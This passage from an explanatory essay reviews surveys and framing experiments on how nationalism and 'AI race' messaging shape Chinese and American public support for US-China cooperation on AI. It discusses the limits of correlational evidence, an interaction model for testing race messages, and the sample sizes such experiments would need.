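Competition with the United States ranked first and uncontrolled AI thirteenth. In the payoff table for the AI race, these respondents would put a low value on $d$, the shared danger, and a low $d$ makes a treaty harder to sustain. Although 79% of them thought the United States was trying to contain China, the respondents rated technological innovation among the areas with more room for US-China cooperation, behind trade, exchanges between people and international security.

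Other surveys found the same mix of suspicion and willingness to cooperate, though these results are not about AI. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues report in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States* that only 17% of Chinese respondents in spring 2025 saw the United States as a friend, but that a majority wanted their government to combine cooperation with containment. The Carter Center's *Threat and Opportunity* found that the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat with which China can potentially cooperate.

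There are reasons to be cautious about all of these figures. Students at China's two leading universities don't represent the country, and online samples tend to miss older and poorer people. Respondents may also avoid answers that could get them into trouble. The students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, and China Brief notes that their support for regulation and cooperation matched their government's position. Their opposition to a pause is harder to attribute to self-censorship, since the question was less political.

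### Why the correlations cannot show what the race frame does

The RAND regression doesn't show that talk of an AI race turns Americans against joint oversight, because it didn't measure how much of that talk people had heard. Even if it had, any link might exist because people who already feared China sought out speakers who promise to beat it.

The relationship between fearing China and choosing the US government may also partly reflect party differences, which the regression did not control for. In spring 2025 "the US government" meant the Trump administration, which Republicans presumably trusted more than Democrats did, and Republicans also care more about competing with China.

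Controlling for party would help with that problem but not with unmeasured traits, such as a general suspicion of foreigners. The randomly assigned messages in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* had weak effects, which is compatible with strong correlations. Views of China that people have held for decades may shape what they think of an AI treaty, while reading a paragraph about a race barely changes those views.

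### Does national identity change the effect of a race message?

To answer this, researchers would measure national identity first, then randomly assign a race text, and then ask about cooperation. A simple equation separates the possible results:

$$\text{Support}=a+bR+cN+d_{RN}RN$$

Here $R$ is 1 for people who read the race text and 0 for everyone else, and $N$ is 1 for nationalists and 0 for others. The coefficient $c$ is the difference between nationalists and others when neither group has read the text, which an ordinary survey can estimate. $d_{RN}$ is the extra effect of the text on nationalists, and estimating it requires an experiment. No published study appears to have run such an experiment on support for AI treaties or joint oversight.

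In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025) tested a message similar to the race framing but did not measure support for international cooperation. They randomly reminded Chinese internet users of the AI competition with the United States or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share their personal data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education.

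The researchers conclude that nationalism is the likely reason, but they inferred this indirectly, from differences by gender and education. The reminders also strengthened people's belief that data helps Chinese companies compete in AI, so respondents may have learned why their data mattered without becoming more nationalistic. The experiment suggests that talk of a race can make people accept a personal sacrifice to help their side, but that doesn't mean they would reject an agreement with the other side.

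*One Schema, Two Verdicts?* (Cheng, 2026) treats technological nationalism as a way of thinking that a product's origin can trigger, rather than a fixed trait. In a preregistered experiment, signals of a technological threat to the nation lowered positive feelings toward a foreign AI system. Participants in another experiment saw the same AI model described as domestic, as a rival power's or as the work of an international open-source community. Cheng concludes that people judge AI partly by the country it represents. If nationalism depends on such cues, a questionnaire that sorts people into nationalists and others could miss the effect, because a race message might bring out nationalism in people who don't usually show it.

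*Which AI do you trust?*, published in Melbourne Asia Review, reports on interviews with 20 regular AI users in Shanghai. Seventeen preferred Chinese tools, and a teacher compared using one to "supporting our own team". But a student who normally used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek switched to ChatGPT for complaints about the university, so that the Chinese government wouldn't find out. Twenty interviews are too few to measure public opinion, but they show that the same person's trust can depend on the task.

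The tone of news can also change how people feel about a rival country. In a test within its 2025 survey, the Center for International Security and Strategy gave three groups of Chinese respondents positive, neutral or negative news about US-China trade, and gave a control group no news. On a scale from 0 to 100, the control group rated the United States at 40.7. The rating was 35.3 after negative news, 48.1 after positive news and 49.8 after neutral news. Since neutral news raised the rating at least as much as positive news, a plain description of the relationship may be enough to improve opinion. However, people can feel warmer toward a country without wanting a treaty with it.

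Framing doesn't always change opinion, even on questions of national interest. *Framing Foreign Aid* tested official Chinese arguments for foreign aid on 2,959 people and found no average effect on support. Support was already high, which left less room for the arguments to raise it.

*Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) found that more nationalistic people held more hawkish views on the South China Sea territorial dispute, and that this relationship was stronger when people attributed hostile motives to the other side. If the same is true of AI, a race message that portrays the rival as hostile should affect nationalists more than one that describes two countries competing for customers.

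The trade and foreign policy experiments mostly found that nationalism made no difference to how people reacted, but they were too small to rule one out. If an experiment had 2,000 people, half of whom read a race text, and half of each group were nationalists, the standard error of the difference between the text's effects on nationalists and on others would be about 4.4 percentage points, twice that of the average effect. The experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 12 percentage points or more. Detecting a 6-point difference would take more than 8,000 people. By the same reasoning, Yeung and Xu would have had a good chance of detecting a difference only if their warnings about China moved nationalists roughly 0.3 points more than other people, which is about as much as the largest average effect in their study.
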